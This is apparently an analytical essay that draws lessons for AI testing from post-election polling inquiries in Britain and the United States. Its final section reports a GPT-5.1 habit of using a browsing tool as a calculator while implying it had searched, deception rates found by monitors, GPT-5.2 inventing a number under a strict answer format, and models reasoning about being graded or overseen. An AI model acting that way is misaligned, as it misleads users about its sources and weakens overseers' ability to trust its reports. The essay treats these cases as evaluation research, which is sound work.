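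The reluctant Conservatives became known as "shy Tories", a phrase that covers two kinds of behaviour. Some people refuse to be interviewed or answer "don't know", and others name a party they do not intend to vote for. The 1992 inquiry found good evidence of the first, since most of those who would not state a preference had voted Conservative in 1987 and most preferred the Conservative leader. It largely rejected the idea that people had lied about their choice, partly because, according to The Independent, voters who recorded their choice in secret did not report more support for the Conservatives.

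By 2015, late swing and shy Tories were both established explanations for polling errors. Heath (2015), in *Why the pre-election polls get it so wrong*, noted within a week of the vote that the shy Tory was back. Survation, a polling company, argued for late swing, and Peter Kellner of YouGov suggested that some Conservatives had misreported their intentions. Both explanations suited pollsters, who could hardly be blamed if people changed their minds or lied. Opinium's *No evidence of a late swing* called late swing the most "comforting and unnerving" explanation, because it would mean that even the best possible poll could fail.

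### Recomputing the published figures

The inquiry first checked for mistakes in the arithmetic. It obtained the raw data for the first, second-to-last and final campaign polls from each of the nine companies, 27 polls in all, and reproduced every published estimate to within rounding. Errors in the population totals used for weighting were also a serious possibility after the polling failure of 1992, but the inquiry compared the totals with official statistics and found them correct.

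A developer can do much the same by recomputing a test score from the model's saved answers. But unlike a poll response such as "Labour", a model's answer has to be interpreted, because somebody must judge whether it is flattering or unsafe. A developer that reruns the same automated grader will reproduce the grader's mistakes.

### Asking the same people again

If many voters had changed their minds late, some people who had told a pollster "Labour" or "don't know" before the election should have reported a Conservative vote afterwards. Six companies re-interviewed their respondents after the election, and the inquiry used the results from five. It left out Opinium's because Opinium had sought interviews only with people who said they had voted, and the inquiry could not correct for those who dropped out. Opinium's own analysis had found no late swing.

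When the inquiry counted the five companies equally, the Conservative lead grew by 1.8 points between the interviews. When it weighted them by sample size, the lead grew by 0.6 points, with a 95% range from −0.2 to 1.6. The inquiry concluded in its report that late swing contributed about one point at most, and the later article gives one and a half. Either figure leaves most of the error unexplained. The true effect may have been smaller, because people tend to remember having voted for the winner.

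The level of support in these interviews reveals more than the change. The Conversation points out that the re-interviewed people still divided about equally between the two parties, even though the result was known by then. Late swing can't explain why the sample still didn't match the actual vote after the election.

Survation based its case for a sudden swing on a telephone poll from the day before the vote, which showed the Conservatives ahead by 37% to 31%. The company didn't publish the poll until the day after the election. It made all the calls between 3pm and 9pm, so the inquiry thought the result was more likely due to chance, or to the kind of person free to talk during those six hours, than to a swing. A poll published after the result is known is weak evidence anyway, because a company would have little reason to publish one that was wrong.

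For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is to repeat the pre-release tests on the system that users now have, which can reveal that the system has changed. The comparison with voters is imperfect because a model's parameters, unlike a voter's opinions, change only when somebody alters them.

### Whether Conservatives lied

The re-interviews also gave an upper limit on how much lying there could have been. Someone who said "Labour" before the election and afterwards admitted voting Conservative would look the same as someone who had changed their mind. The inquiry had found few people whose answers changed in this way, whatever the reason.

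That left the possibility that people lied both times. To test it, the inquiry used two surveys carried out after the election, the British Election Study and the British Social Attitudes survey. Both chose addresses at random, selected one adult at each, and sent interviewers back repeatedly to those who were out. They found Conservative leads of 7 and 6 points, close to the real lead, and both slightly overstated the Conservative share. Researchers generally find that people are more embarrassed in front of an interviewer than on a web form, so if shame had made Conservatives lie to pollsters, these surveys should have understated the Conservative lead even more than the online polls did.

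Some commentators thought that answers to other poll questions had revealed the hidden Conservatives. Voters rated David Cameron, the Conservative leader, above Labour's Ed Miliband and trusted his party more on the economy, yet the two parties were level on voting intention. But people who backed neither party also rated the leaders. In the British Election Study, supporters of other parties gave Cameron 4.1 out of 10 and Miliband 3.3, and people who had not voted gave them 4.2 and 3.8. Cameron could therefore lead on such questions even if no Conservatives had lied about how they would vote.

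The inquiry rejected deliberate misreporting as a cause, although it acknowledged that consistent lying is very difficult to rule out completely. It had no reason to reject the other kind of shy Tory, who refuses to take part in polls. If Conservatives refuse more often than other people, the sample will contain too few of them. The inquiry mentioned such refusals as one way a sample can go wrong, but did not claim they caused the error in 2015.

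A developer worried that a model recognises tests can present the same task once as an obvious test and once as ordinary use, and compare what the model does. If its behaviour differs, the model may be concealing something, like a voter who knows how she intends to vote and lies to a pollster, or it may just be responding differently to different text.

### Wording, overseas voters and turnout

Some critics thought pollsters would have found more Conservatives if they had first asked about party leaders or the economy, because people might then name the party that fitted their other answers. In different rounds of the British Election Study's online survey, researchers had put the voting question at the start, after a question on the most important issue, or near the end, after many questions about politics. The Conservative share did not depend on where the voting question came.

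Another dispute was over whether polls should ask people about their own constituency, the district that elects one member of parliament. In 225 local polls, Lord Ashcroft, who commissions his own polling, had asked everyone a general question and then a constituency question. The constituency question came closer to the result in 71% of these polls, though mostly for the smaller parties. The British Election Study assigned people at random to one question or the other, and found more Conservatives with the general question. Random assignment is the better test because Ashcroft's respondents had all answered the general question just before the constituency one. The inquiry concluded that wording had not caused the error.

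Developers can also reorder or rephrase their test questions, and far more cheaply than pollsters can. They should not expect the same reassuring result, because *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that a model's measured safety can depend on the question format.

The polls left out overseas voters, but this could explain very little of their error. Only 105,845 overseas voters were registered, or 0.2% of the electorate. About two-thirds of all registered voters took part in the election, so if every overseas voter had voted, they would have cast about 0.3% of the ballots. Even if all of them had chosen the Conservatives, they could have added only about 0.3 points to the party's lead.

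By the same reasoning, Anthropic's misdirected requests could have lowered an average test score only slightly in August 2025, when they made up 0.8% of traffic. The reasoning is much less useful for a rare behaviour, because a tiny group of voters can't change a result by much when every vote counts once, but 0.2% of a model's traffic could contain every dangerous answer it gives.

The turnout explanation took more work to test. Pollsters give more weight to people who seem more likely to vote, and after the election some commentators blamed "lazy Labour" supporters who had promised to vote and then stayed at home. The inquiry recalculated the polls using only people who later said they had voted. The results ranged from a Labour lead of 2.1 points to a Conservative lead of 0.5 points. This was close to the published polls, so the pollsters would have been about as wrong even if they had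 known in advance which respondents would say they had voted.

Some people also say after an election that they voted when they did not, so the British Election Study checked its respondents' claims against official records. Of those who said they had voted Labour, 12% had not voted, compared with 8% of those who said they had voted Conservative. Removing these non-voters raised the Conservative lead by 1.6 points, but a difference that size could have arisen by chance.

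A developer can similarly replace the proportions it assumed in testing with those it later observes in use. It can observe use directly instead of relying on what people say they did. But unlike voters, who cast at most one vote each, a few heavy users can account for much of a model's traffic.

### Direct evidence that the samples were wrong

The other explanations accounted for only a point or two of the error, which left the samples as the remaining cause to consider. The inquiry also checked the samples within the groups that pollsters used for weighting, where a good sample should still match the public.

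Weighting can give people aged 45 to 64 their proper share of a poll, but it can't correct for respondents who are more inclined to Labour than other people their age. The inquiry compared the polls with the two random surveys and found that the polls greatly underestimated the Conservative lead in this age range. The polls were also wrong about the lead within regions, and the errors were largest where the Conservatives were strongest, such as the South East and South West.

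The regional comparison is the more convincing of the two because it uses actual votes. The age comparison assumes that the random surveys were right about each age group, but only about half the people they selected took part, and the British Election Study overestimated the Conservative share by more than chance would explain.

Postal voters are another example. They made up 21% of the polls' weighted samples and 20.9% of the ballots, so the polls included the right proportion of them. But the postal voters in the polls were unrepresentative. They split evenly between the Conservatives and Labour, at 35% each, while the British Election Study found that 45% of postal voters chose the Conservatives and 29% chose Labour.

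In AI testing, this is called a distribution shift hidden inside the categories. A developer can look for one by comparing test results with real use within each situation. The inquiry had an official count for each region, but a developer has none for each situation, so it must sample real conversations and grade them. Having stored conversations is a great advantage over pollsters, who can't interview people who refuse. The main gap is that, before a release, all those conversations took place with an earlier model.

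The inquiry also showed how a sample of easily reached people can mislead. From the British Social Attitudes survey, it kept only the people whom interviewers had reached on the first visit, then weighted them by the characteristics pollsters usually use. This group gave Labour an 8-point lead, although the full survey had the Conservatives 6 points ahead. In the British Election Study, the same procedure cut the Conservative lead from 7 points to between 1 and 3. The people who were at home and willing to talk on the first visit leaned more to Labour than others of the same age, sex and region.

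Sturgis and colleagues use this to illustrate how quota sampling can fail, and warn against treating it as evidence of what happened in the polls. Online pollsters, for example, don't send interviewers to people's homes. Developers face a similar risk if they rely on conversations that users choose to send as feedback. They could compare these with a random selection of all conversations. But although an interviewer can always call again, privacy rules may keep a developer from reading conversations that users didn't submit.

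### The inquiry's doubts about its own reasoning

The inquiry said it was "not very satisfactory" to reach a conclusion only by eliminating alternatives, particularly since some of the eliminations rested on imperfect evidence. It would have doubted the method if the result had been to blame overseas voters. It trusted the conclusion that sampling was at fault partly because quota sampling has known weaknesses and partly because earlier inquiries had found the same kind of fault.

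Elimination fails if the true cause is missing from the list. It can also fail if investigators dismiss several small causes one at a time without adding them up. That would have been a serious mistake in 1992. For 2015, the highest estimates above were 1.8 points for late swing and 1.6 for exaggerated turnout. Even if both were correct and could be added together, they would explain only about half of the error.

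That sum is possible because the election result showed exactly how large the error was, whereas a developer usually has only an estimate of how much there is to explain. Developers have also had less time to compile a list of possible causes. British pollsters had been publishing election polls, and occasionally explaining their failures, since 1945.

The inquiry did not identify the characteristic that made the samples lean towards Labour. It doubted that anyone would find a single one, since pollsters would probably already be weighting by it if it existed. Several characteristics may have interacted, or the party people supported may have affected their willingness to answer, in which case pollsters could not fully detect the problem by asking about anything else. American pollsters had a similar difficulty after 2016.

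Correcting the age mix among older respondents would have changed almost nothing, even though the mix was wrong and seemed a plausible cause of the polls' error. Pollsters usually treated everyone aged 65 and over as one group. In the three polls that recorded exact ages, that group contained too many people under 70, too few over 75, and apparently nobody aged 90 or more. Older people did favour the Conservatives, but the Conservative lead was almost the same across the group, at 21 points among the over-74s and 22 points among the younger pensioners.

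Other signs suggested that the samples contained too many people interested in politics. All but one of the polls overestimated how many people had voted in 2010. The overestimate was especially large for those aged 18 to 24, only about a third of whom had been old enough to vote then. This imbalance may be closer to the true cause, but the inquiry did not measure how much of the error it explained.

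### Why similar methods had worked in 2010

In *BPC/MRS Enquiry into Election Polling 2015*, a response from the polling company Ipsos MORI, Mortimore, Baines and colleagues (2017) accept most of the inquiry's findings but ask why the same methods had given good forecasts in 2010. They also dispute that their own poll contained too few Conservatives. The poll's figures below are shares of all adults, including those who did not vote.

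| | Final Ipsos MORI poll | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 24.7% | 22.4% |
| Labour | 24.1% | 18.5% |
| Other parties | 20.7% | 18.5% |
| Did not vote | 30.5% | 40.6% |

The poll had slightly too many Conservatives, far too many Labour voters, and far too few non-voters. Mortimore and colleagues think this happened because people uninterested in politics seldom agree to answer polls. To fill a quota, the pollster replaces them with people of the same age and class who do agree, and in the groups affected, the replacements often vote Labour.

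The same bias may already have existed in 2010 without noticeably distorting the forecast. That year, 74% of Labour supporters told Ipsos MORI that they were certain to vote, compared with 85% of Conservatives. The company counted only people who were certain, so it removed a larger share of Labour supporters than of Conservatives from its forecast. In 2015 the figures were 86% for Labour and 84% for the Conservatives, so this filter no longer offset the bias. If the company had applied the 2010 turnout pattern to its 2015 interviews, it would have forecast a Conservative victory by 38% to 32%.

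On this account, two errors had cancelled out in 2010 and one of them then disappeared. The company could not confirm this. Labour supporters might instead have become more inclined to exaggerate, though the inquiry found little sign that they exaggerated more than Conservatives in 2015.

Developers should be equally careful with a test that predicted the last release well. Ipsos MORI could not poll the electorate of 2010 again, but developers can investigate such a test by rerunning it on the old model with one correction removed at a time.

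### A correct lead from incorrect shares

The twelfth final poll, by SurveyMonkey, gave the Conservatives a lead of 6 points, which was almost exactly right. The company recruited people in an unusual way, by inviting them when they finished other surveys on its website. One accurate poll is not enough to show that this method produced a better sample.

But SurveyMonkey had the Conservatives on 34% and Labour on 28%, roughly four points and three points too low, so the errors nearly cancelled in its estimate of the Conservative lead. It also had the Greens on 8%, more than twice their actual share. Across all parties, its shares were wrong by about 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the twelve polls together. Only 10% of its respondents had little or no interest in politics, compared with 41% in the British Election Study, and 5% had no educational qualifications, compared with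 26%.

Errors in an AI test can cancel out in the same way, so a developer should compare the rates in each situation before adopting the test that came closest overall. This will often be harder for the developer than it was for the inquiry, because an election gives an exact figure for each party, while a developer may have graded too few conversations to know the rate in each situation.

### When the polls agreed

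The polling companies all used quota samples and similar weighting, so a bias in who answered polls could affect every company's results. Their agreement still made the forecast look reliable, and commentators treated each new poll showing a tie as confirmation.

The polls also agreed more closely than would normally happen by chance. If two parties each have 34% of the vote, the lead in a simple random sample of 1,000 people will typically be wrong by about 2.6 points. Four companies interviewed between 1,000 and 1,200 people for their final polls, and their Conservative leads were 1, 1, 1 and 0 points. Many polls are weighted by past vote, which should make them vary somewhat less than simple random samples, but these four still varied remarkably little.

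The variance between the leads reported by different polling companies, adjusted for sample size, fell by about half over the campaign. Across the campaign as a whole, telephone polls showed a Conservative lead of about 2 points and online polls showed a Labour lead of nearly 1, but this difference disappeared in the final polls.

Pollsters call this herding. It can happen without anyone copying or cheating, because each company has to decide how to treat undecided voters and which characteristics to weight by. If one reasonable choice produces a seven-point lead and another produces a tie, and every other company is reporting a tie, the second choice will look safer. Companies can also hold back a poll that seems odd, or keep interviewing until it seems less odd.

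The inquiry tested how much these choices mattered by weighting all nine final polls in the same way. The results then ranged from a Labour lead of 4 points to a Conservative lead of 2, a much wider spread than the companies had published. Five companies had changed their methods during the campaign, but those changes explained only a small part of the narrowing in the spread. The narrowing was also not statistically significant. The inquiry concluded that herding may have contributed, and thought deliberate collusion unlikely.

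Herding towards the average would have hidden the uncertainty, but it would not have created the error in favour of Labour, because companies that gather around an unbiased average remain unbiased. Herding towards a tie, which protects a company from naming the wrong winner, could have produced both the agreement and the error. However, even when all the polls were weighted in the same way, none came close to the true Conservative lead, so the underlying interview data must have been wrong as well.

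When several safety tests give similar results for a model, a developer can check whether they share prompts, graders or authors, and rescore the saved answers with a different grader. Ten tests scored by the same faulty grader will agree even if the ten teams that built them never saw each other's work. The inquiry recommended that pollsters register each poll's planned size and method before starting. Registration would reveal suppressed polls and late changes, but not a fault that every company shared from the beginning.

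### Trying the repairs

After 2015, Ipsos MORI changed both its sample and the way it judged who would vote. It set quotas for education and weighted by education and newspaper readership, to bring in more people with little interest in politics. It also began to consider how often people had voted before, as well as whether they said they were certain to vote. Together, the changes raised the Conservative lead by 6.4 points when applied to about 5,000 interviews from early 2016, slightly more than the company's error in 2015.

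The first major trial was the June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Ipsos MORI's final poll put Remain on 52%, but Remain got 48%. The company would have forecast 49% if it had used its new sample with its old turnout question. It thinks it had largely solved the sampling problem, but that its new turnout method discounted young working-class people who did vote this time.

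## The American polls of 2016 to 2024: a known fault corrected, the error repeated

The British inquiry of 2015 concluded that the samples were wrong but could not find the characteristic that made them wrong. After the American presidential election of 2016, investigators found a specific fault, and most pollsters corrected it before the next election. In 2020 the polls were off in the same direction again, by a larger margin.

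The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, reviewed the polls after each presidential election from 2016 to 2024. Its reviewers measured errors on the margin, which is the Democrat's percentage minus the Republican's. If a poll puts the Democrat four points ahead and she wins by one, the error is three points. The average error ignores direction, but in the lean, errors towards one party cancel errors towards the other.

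### What went wrong in 2016

In the national polls of 2016, Hillary Clinton, the Democrat, led Donald Trump by about three points, and she won the popular vote by two. But the presidency is decided state by state, and the state polls missed by 5.1 points on average, overstating Clinton's margin by an average of 3.0 points. In Wisconsin, which Trump narrowly won, they overstated it by 6.5 points. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, found the most evidence for two causes, which were voters deciding late and samples containing too many graduates.

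In Wisconsin's exit poll, 14% of voters said they had decided in the final week, and that group chose Trump by 59% to 30%. Those who had decided earlier favoured Hillary Clinton by two points, so the late deciders added about 4.3 points to Trump's margin. That could explain up to two-thirds of the Wisconsin polls' lean towards Clinton, if people remembered correctly when they had decided. The same calculation gives only 1.4 points in Michigan and 0.8 nationally.

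After the 2016 election, the Pew Research Center re-interviewed 1,254 voters it had polled beforehand. About 11% reported a different choice from the one they had given before, a normal share. In earlier elections, such voters had split fairly evenly between the candidates, but in 2016 they favoured Trump by 16 points. As in Britain, the re-interviews could not show whether these voters had changed their minds or had concealed their choice earlier. Other tests did not support the idea of "shy" Trump voters, the American version of the shy Tories. In telephone polls with live interviewers, for example, Trump beat his polling margin by 1.4 points, about as much as Republican Senate candidates beat theirs (1.3 points).

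People with degrees answer polls more often than other people, and in 2016 they favoured Hillary Clinton. The University of New Hampshire's final poll had her 11 points ahead in a state she won by 0.4 points. Its director, Andrew Smith, had not weighted by education. When he did so afterwards, the poll showed a tie, and PolitiFact quotes him as saying that "everything snapped back to being accurate". The match was this close partly by luck, because with 707 likely voters, chance can move the lead by about seven points either way.

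Smith had left education out because it had made no difference before. The samples had contained too many graduates for years, but in 2012 the people with the least schooling and those with postgraduate degrees both strongly favoured Barack Obama, so a surplus of one group made up for a shortage of the other. In 2016 support for the Democrat rose steadily with education, and the surplus of graduates became a serious fault.

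Elsewhere, weighting by education removed only part of the error. A Michigan State University poll had Hillary Clinton 17 points ahead in Michigan, which she lost by 0.2. Weighting by education would still have left her 10 points ahead. The university did most of its interviews before mid-October, so it missed any later swing, but in the exit poll, people who decided in the final week accounted for only 1.4 points. Kennedy and colleagues also compared five online pollsters across the same seven contests. The two that didn't weight by education did about as well as the three that did. The firms differed in other ways, so the comparison is crude, but it was an early sign that weighting by education might not be enough.

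### A larger error in 2020

Only 18% of the final polls in Michigan in 2016 had weighted by education, and 52% of the national ones. By 2020 most pollsters did. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, found details of the weighting for 317 of the 438 state polls from the last two weeks, and 92% of those accounted for education. (The lead author is Josh Clinton of Vanderbilt University, not the candidate.)

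The 2020 national polls were still off by 4.5 points on average, the largest error in 40 years. They overstated the margin of Joe Biden, the Democrat, by an average of 3.9 points, and state polls overstated his margin by 4.3. All 66 national polls from the last two weeks of the campaign correctly had Biden ahead, although the average error of the national polls was twice that of 2016.

The 2016 diagnosis may still have been right, since the polls of 2020 might have leaned even further without weighting by education. But another cause must have pushed the polls in the same direction in 2020, and it may already have affected them in 2016, when most of the attention went to the missing education weights. An AI developer who finds a real defect after an incident can also miss another cause if nobody checks how much of the behaviour the defect explains.

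### What the task force ruled out

Late deciders were too few to explain the error. Only 4% of respondents in state polls from the last two weeks named neither main candidate, and only 3.5% in those from the last three days. Even if all of that 3.5% had voted for Trump, the margin would have moved by 3.5 points, less than the 3.9-point lean towards Biden in those polls. A late swing should also have made the last polls much more accurate than earlier ones, but the lean fell only from 4.3 points over the last two weeks to 3.9 in the last three days. In the national exit poll, about 5% of voters had decided in the final week. They favoured Trump by 12 points while everyone else favoured Biden by 4, so they shifted the overall margin by about 0.8 points (5% of the 16-point difference between the two groups).

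The error was larger in races where Trump was not a candidate. Polls for senators and governors were 6.0 points too favourable to the Democrats. Someone embarrassed to support Trump has no obvious reason to hide a vote for a different Republican. Some people may have hidden both votes to be consistent, but that would make the two errors similar. The difference also appeared within individual states, so it wasn't merely a result of Senate races being held in states that were hard to poll. This is good evidence that respondents did not lie about Trump, but it doesn't rule out that Trump supporters refused to take part.

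The task force compared 13 state polls with official voting records, which show who voted but not for whom, to test whether Biden's supporters had said they would vote and then failed to. In Arizona, 94% of the Biden supporters who had said they would vote did so, compared with 93% of the Trump supporters who had said the same. The only poll in which Biden's supporters were less likely than Trump's to vote as they had said was in Michigan, where 83% of Biden's did and 85% of Trump's did. The 13 polls came from only two pollsters, so errors in predicting turnout may still have affected polls by others who identified likely voters differently.

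During the pandemic many more people voted early or by post, and Democrats did so more than Republicans. A poll with too many early voters would therefore have favoured Biden. In 23 state polls, the proportion of early voters was correct on average, but the polls overstated Biden's margin among early voters by 8 points and understated it among election-day voters by 3. The British polls of 2015 had made the same mistake with postal voters.

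The task force then reweighted a set of telephone polls to match the actual election result and checked which groups had to grow or shrink. If the polls had contained too few people without degrees, for example, that group should have grown noticeably. But in one national poll, the share of college graduates stayed at 39.1% and the white share rose by only 0.8 points. The large changes were in party, with Republicans rising from 30.7% to 33.7% of the sample and Democrats falling from 35.7% to 33.5%.

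### Too few Republicans, or the wrong Republicans

A poll with the right number of Republicans could produce the same reweighting result as a poll with too few, if the Republicans who answered were less loyal to Trump than those who did not. In an invented example, half of all voters are Republicans, half are Democrats, and the election is a tie.

| | All voters | Poll A | Poll B |
|---|---|---|---|
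| Republicans' share | 50% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Republicans who choose Trump | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| Democrats who choose Biden | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Biden's total | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| Biden's lead | 0 | 4 points | 4 points |

Poll A has too few Republicans, but the ones it has are typical. Poll B has the right number of Republicans, but too many of them prefer Biden. Both polls show Biden four points ahead in a tied race.

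Weighting by party would correct Poll A but not Poll B, much as reweighting by length corrected only one of the two invented chat tests.

An investigator cannot tell which kind of poll they have by reweighting it to the election result. To turn a 52–48 Biden lead into a tie, the investigator counts each Trump voter slightly more and each Biden voter slightly less. This raises the Republican share by 1.6 points in Poll A (from 47.5% to 49.1%) and by 1.5 points in Poll B (from 50% to 51.5%). To tell the polls apart, the investigator would need to know the true share of voters who consider themselves Republicans, and there is no official count of that.

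Some evidence suggests that 2020 was at least partly like Poll B. In one national poll, 23% of the likely voters came from the fifth of the country where Trump was strongest, which cast only 20% of the actual votes. The poll over-represented people from those places, yet its estimates of the vote were furthest off there.

Similarly, in a Wisconsin poll, respondents' recalled 2016 votes gave Trump a 3-point lead, close to his real lead of 1 point. To make the same poll match the 2020 result, the task force had to raise that recalled lead to 12 points. Perhaps the 2016 Trump voters who responded were more likely to have switched to Biden than those who didn't. Or Trump's 2016 voters may have turned out again in 2020 at a higher rate than Hillary Clinton's, in which case the sample should have contained more of them. In practice, the 46 polls that weighted by party and the 22 that weighted by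 past vote were no more accurate than the 249 that did neither.

New voters are another possible source of the error. In a Michigan poll, 14% of respondents said they had not voted in 2016, but the true share was 27% or 34%, according to two databases built from voting records. Biden led by 39 points among these respondents, but a rough estimate from the change in each party's votes since 2016 suggests a lead of about 18. If the polls overstated Biden's lead by 20 points among 30% of voters, that alone would produce six points of error, more than the polls' average lean.

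Even if new voters caused the whole error, reweighting would still make party look like the cause. It can't add the new Trump voters who never answered, so it can only give more weight to Trump voters who are already in the sample, and most of them are Republicans.

### Why the inquiry could not name a cause

The task force concluded that at least some of the error occurred because some people did not take part in polls. It could not say more without knowing how those people had voted. Nobody knew, because ballots are secret, and interviewing more of the people who do answer polls would not show this.

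Clinton and colleagues think it plausible that Trump's strongest supporters refused to take part because he had called the polls fake. The polls erred further towards Biden in states Trump had won easily in 2016 (5.3 points) than in states he had lost heavily (about 3.5). Such refusals would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if Biden's supporters in Republican states were unusually keen to tell pollsters how much they disliked Trump.

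The task force called its own report "unsatisfyingly inconclusive", but it was right not to settle on one explanation. If it had blamed the error on too few Republicans in the polls, the obvious remedy would have been to weight by party, which fails if the Republicans who answer are unrepresentative of those who don't. Pollsters still learned from the report that more interviews in the last days of a campaign, or another adjustment for age or race, would probably not have prevented the error.

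AI developers can face the same difficulty, for example when they no longer have the exact version of the system that misbehaved. Their post-mortem should then list the remaining explanations and the evidence that would distinguish between them.

### Better polls in 2024

The polls improved in 2024, when Trump beat the Democrat Kamala Harris. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, in *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, examined 611 estimates of individual races from 403 surveys. The average error was 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020. The estimates still leaned towards the Democrats by 2.7 points, compared with 4.6 in 2020.

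They also recalculated the errors of earlier years from a fuller collection of polls, so their figures for 2016 and 2020 differ slightly from those of the earlier reviews. For the presidential race alone, in percentage points, they are:

| | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National polls: average error | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| National polls: lean to the Democrat | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| State polls: average error | 5.7 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
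| State polls: lean to the Democrat | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

The 2024 state polls were the most accurate since 1944, but they improved on 2016 mostly because their errors were less scattered. Their average error fell by 2.7 points, while their lean toward one side fell by only 0.7. The national polls were less accurate in 2024 than in 2016, when many people thought polling had failed, and their lean was more than twice as large. Nearly all of the error in 2024 was in one direction, so averaging more polls would hardly have reduced it.

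Some of the improvement since 2020 could have come from pollsters concentrating more on swing states, where the average error was 2.3 points, compared with 4.3 in other states. About two-thirds of the state estimates in 2024 were for swing states. If only half had been, the average error would have been 3.3 points instead of 3.0, so the choice of states probably explains only a small part of the improvement.

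Pasek and colleagues found no method that clearly explained the rest. Polls that weighted by party were slightly more accurate, as were those with detailed models of who would vote. But the differences were small, and firms that use one of these methods often use the other too.

Weighting by past vote looked promising in one experiment. The task force took raw data from some pollsters and weighted it in several ways. Demographic weights alone left a lean of about five points, and adding people's 2020 votes reduced it to 3.4. Among published polls, however, those that used past vote were not consistently more accurate. The adjustment can also make a poll more accurate without correcting whatever keeps Republicans out of polls. Most people voted for the same party in 2024 as in 2020, so adjusting a sample towards the last result will usually bring it close to the next one. But the poll may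 then miss a real change in the electorate.

Republican polling firms were also slightly more accurate than others in 2024. They may have understood the electorate better, or they may publish figures that favour Republicans every year, which would make them more accurate whenever other polls lean towards the Democrats. The 2022 results favour the second explanation, because the polls did not lean towards the Democrats that year and the Republican firms were no more accurate than others.

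The same problem had arisen in 2016 with a firm called Trafalgar, the only pollster to forecast Trump victories in both Michigan and Pennsylvania. Trafalgar credited a question about how people's neighbours would vote, which was meant to reveal shy Trump supporters. But it had also sampled registered voters who had not voted for years, and it overestimated Trump in all six closely fought states it polled. Kennedy and colleagues suggested that the neighbour question might have offset a different fault, such as too many graduates in the sample, since Trafalgar apparently did not record education. Its correct forecasts therefore could not show that its theory of shy voters was right.

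The polls of 2024 also agreed unusually closely, and some observers suspected herding, in which firms adjust their figures to match their rivals'. Pasek and colleagues compared each firm's results with other polls released in the week before and the week after. A herding firm's results should be closer to the earlier polls, which it could see, than to the later ones. Only one firm showed this pattern. The polls more likely agreed because many pollsters had adopted similar weighting.

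Several faults suspected in 2020 remained in 2024. The polls had too few Republicans relative to Democrats in Republican areas, and too few people who had not voted in 2020, many of whom now favoured Trump. They also overstated Harris's support among Hispanic voters. Most pollsters had assumed turnout would be distributed much as in 2020, but it rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden. The task force thinks this explains a moderate share of the remaining lean.

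The 2020 task force had predicted how the polls would perform in later elections under different explanations for the error. If the pandemic had caused it, the error should have disappeared by 2024. If the cause was people who vote only in presidential elections, the polls should do well in the 2022 midterms, when Americans elect Congress but not a president, and lean to the Democrats again in 2024. The results matched the second prediction, with the polls leaning 0.6 points to the Republicans in 2022 and 2.7 to the Democrats in 2024. But the same pattern would appear if the problem were specific to Trump, who was a candidate in 2016, 2020 and 2024 but in neither midterm between them. Only a presidential election without Trump on the ballot could separate these two explanations, because both predict small errors in midterms.

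## Behaviour that tests fail to draw out: the case of GPT-5.1

In an elicitation failure, a model shows a behaviour less under test than in use. This is fairly easy to check for, because a developer can put the same request to the same model as often as it likes and change one thing at a time. It is also easy to assert without checking, because "the model knew it was being tested" can explain almost any gap between tests and real use.

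### What GPT-5.1 did

The reasoning version of GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and class it as a new form of reward hacking. The answer might well be right, but a user could believe it came from a web page when the model had only done arithmetic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the same habit as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model may do it to avoid citations. Williams and colleagues do not say which fault in training produced the habit, so there is much less public evidence about its origin than about that of the goblins.

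OpenAI reported that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in its study of the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's earlier *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that monitors reading the models' written reasoning found deception in 7.7% of GPT-5.1's real traffic and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's, but it does not break these figures down.

In December 2025, OpenAI first described tests that replay old conversations with real users. It called them "production evaluations" and now calls them deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of such a replay "would have surfaced" calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. In its own summary, OpenAI describes the work less precisely and at one point credits the method with finding the behaviour before release, although the finding was retrospective. The researchers call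 the finding limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour.

If the audit would have found the behaviour, the pre-release tests probably missed it because they did not cover it. OpenAI was not tracking the behaviour at the time, and the model showed it in replayed conversations without special effort to provoke it. Nothing published suggests that GPT-5.1 behaved better because it recognised a test.

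### When artificial tests rank two models differently from real use

The GPT-5.2 card also shows how much artificial tests can differ from real traffic. OpenAI measured deception in several ways, and which model did better depended on the measure.

| Share of responses judged deceptive | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had drawn deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
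| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Questions about a missing image, lenient format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tasks with a broken tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |

Someone who saw only the missing-image and coding results would have expected GPT-5.2 to deceive users more often. OpenAI found that some of the missing-image prompts demanded a strict format, such as only an integer, which left the model no room to say that there was no image. GPT-5.2 followed the format and made up a number. That is a real fault, but few users ask about a missing image and accept only a number as the answer. The two kinds of test contain different situations, which can explain why their results differ without assuming that the model recognised it was being tested.

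### How recognisable the tests were

Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model sort finished transcripts. They also searched the written reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how it was being graded or overseen, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

| | Real traffic | Conventional tests |
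|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the transcript a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

In replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. The separate copy labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests.

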